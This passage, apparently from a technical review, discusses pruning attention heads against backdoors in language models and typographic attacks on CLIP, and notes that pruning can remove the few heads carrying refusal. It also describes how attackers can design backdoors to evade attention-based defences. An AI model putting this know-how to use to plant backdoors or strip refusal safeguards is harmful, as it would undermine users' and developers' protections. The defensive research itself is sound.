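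Single heads can also matter in larger language models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) replaced the attention of individual heads with uniform attention in the layers most involved in a backdoor. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack's success rate fell by between 38.2% and 60.2%, depending on the trigger. The altered heads still passed on information, so the test doesn't show what deleting them would do.

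Deleting the heads that a trigger uses would also harm the model if it needs them for ordinary inputs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with one, eight and 24 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output to another language. Some of the heads that respond to the trigger also represent French or German in normal use, so removing them to disable the backdoor could make the model worse at those languages.

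### Typographic attacks on CLIP

In a typographic attack, text in an image can make CLIP misclassify an object. If someone sticks a note saying "banana" on another object, CLIP may label that object a banana. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights, and the text is plainly visible.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that pass written words to the class token, the position that CLIP uses for its final answer. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured each head's attention from the class token to the image patches. A head's score was the share of this attention that fell on patches with text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

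Their method then goes through the heads from the highest score down, switching off a head only if that improves accuracy on images with misleading text. It stops when clean accuracy has fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. It needs no training, and it selected between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads in five versions of CLIP.

The results below are for 100 classes of ImageNet, with and without a misleading word on each image:

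| CLIP version | Heads switched off | Clean, before | Clean, after | With text, before | With text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% | 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% | 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% | 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% | 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% | 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% |

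Switching off the heads recovered 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the added text. On 1,000 real photographs with handwritten notes, ViT-L's accuracy also rose, from 54.4% to 71.0%. The largest drop on ordinary images was 1.7 points, when ViT-L classified types of aircraft.

The method also worked on a version of CLIP trained to classify skin lesions. Adding misleading text to the images lowered its accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%. With the selected heads turned off, the model scored 81.4% on the altered images and 84.4% on the originals.

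These heads look redundant only because object classification rarely requires reading. On a word-recognition test with a short list of possible answers, the modification lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0%. Hufe and colleagues accept this loss and advise against using the modified models for tasks that involve text.

One such specialist, a head in ViT-B, can go unnoticed on most ordinary images. In this head, the class token usually attends relatively little to the image patches and more to itself, but its attention to the patches increases when the image contains text. Hufe and colleagues found that the ordinary photographs with the strongest response contained incidental text, such as watermarks. When they forced the selected heads to keep more attention on the class token, the attacks became less effective, which supports the view that these heads contribute to the attacks' success.

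Hufe and colleagues switched off only the heads' contributions to the class token. The heads still ran and updated the image patches, so this isn't full head pruning. Deleting their weights might affect accuracy differently.

Hufe and colleagues tested a simpler defence, using a text detector to find the words in an image and then blurring them. This gave between 68.5% and 80.8% accuracy on the altered ImageNet images, beating switching off heads in all five versions. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original. But the detector has to process every image, whereas an engineer selects the heads only once.

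### Heads that carry refusal

Removing heads can also take away protection. Researchers report that much of a safety-tuned language model's refusal of harmful requests can depend on a very small number of heads. An engineer who prunes a model to make it faster could weaken this safeguard by accident. Ordinary benchmarks contain few harmful requests, so a head that matters only for refusing them would get a low importance score.

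Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and refusal depends on three of them. If an engineer removes 20% of the heads at random, the chance of losing at least one of the three is $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%. Removing the heads that rank as least important on ordinary text could raise or lower that risk, depending on whether the three heads are also useful for ordinary text.

A higher refusal rate after pruning doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer, because it might also be refusing more harmless requests. Engineers need to measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests before and after pruning.

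### Why average importance misses these heads

Backdoors, typographic attacks and refusal all involve heads that matter mainly on a narrow set of inputs, so these heads' effects barely show in an average over a whole test set. For example, a hypothetical head might score 0.02 on ordinary inputs and 5.0 on inputs with a trigger. Its average score is 0.02 on a test set with no triggers, and only 0.025 if one input in a thousand contains the trigger. Its ranking hardly changes, even though the head largely determines the answer whenever the trigger appears.

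The gradient score has no sign, so a head that carries a backdoor could score the same as one that carries refusal, even though removing the backdoor head would help and removing the refusal head would do harm.

Removing heads works against these attacks because the attacker depends on a particular mechanism. General perturbations leave more options. Let $\mathcal{S}_1$ be the changes that work through the removed heads and $\mathcal{S}_2$ the other changes that the threat model allows. The attacker can choose the better of the two:

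$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_1\cup\mathcal{S}_2}\mathcal{L}=\max\Bigl\{\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_1}\mathcal{L},\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_2}\mathcal{L}\Bigr\}$$

Pruning may lower the first term and leave the second unchanged. An attacker with only a fixed trigger then fails more often, but PGD can still search for a change in $\mathcal{S}_2$. The gains against written words are therefore weak evidence of robustness to small pixel changes, which Hufe and colleagues did not test. The typographic heads are also in the second half of CLIP, whereas the heads with high Shapley values for robustness to pixel changes were in the first block.

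### Attackers who know which heads are gone

An attacker must design a backdoor before anyone prunes the model. If the attacker doesn't expect pruning, learning later which heads are missing may not help much, because the trigger and the remaining weights are already fixed. But future attackers can learn from a published defence what to avoid.

PURE relies on heads attending differently to clean and triggered text, and it misses heads whose attention is focused on both. A backdoor that relied on such heads would be harder to prune without losing clean accuracy. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) reports that a later attack resists some checks based on attention patterns. *Pruning and Malicious Injection* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can also put a backdoor in a head slot judged unimportant.

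Jin and colleagues tested their classification defence against five kinds of backdoor, and Chapagain and colleagues tested theirs against two. All of these attacks existed before the defences, so the results don't show whether either defence would work against a backdoor designed to survive it.

In a typographic attack, the attacker can still change the text after the engineer has switched off the heads. Hufe and colleagues say they could not test an attack adapted to their defence because adding text is not differentiable, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. But an adaptive attack can search without gradients, as TextFooler does. A similar search could vary the wording, size and position of the text, and running it on the original CLIP as well would give a fair comparison.

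With its selected heads off, ViT-bigG still recognised 54.5% of the words in the easier reading test, so some written information remains for such an attack to use. Other heads might also compensate for the missing ones, as in self-repair. Hufe and colleagues warn that written words could still influence larger systems that use CLIP's patch vectors as well as its class token, such as the image assistant LLaVA.
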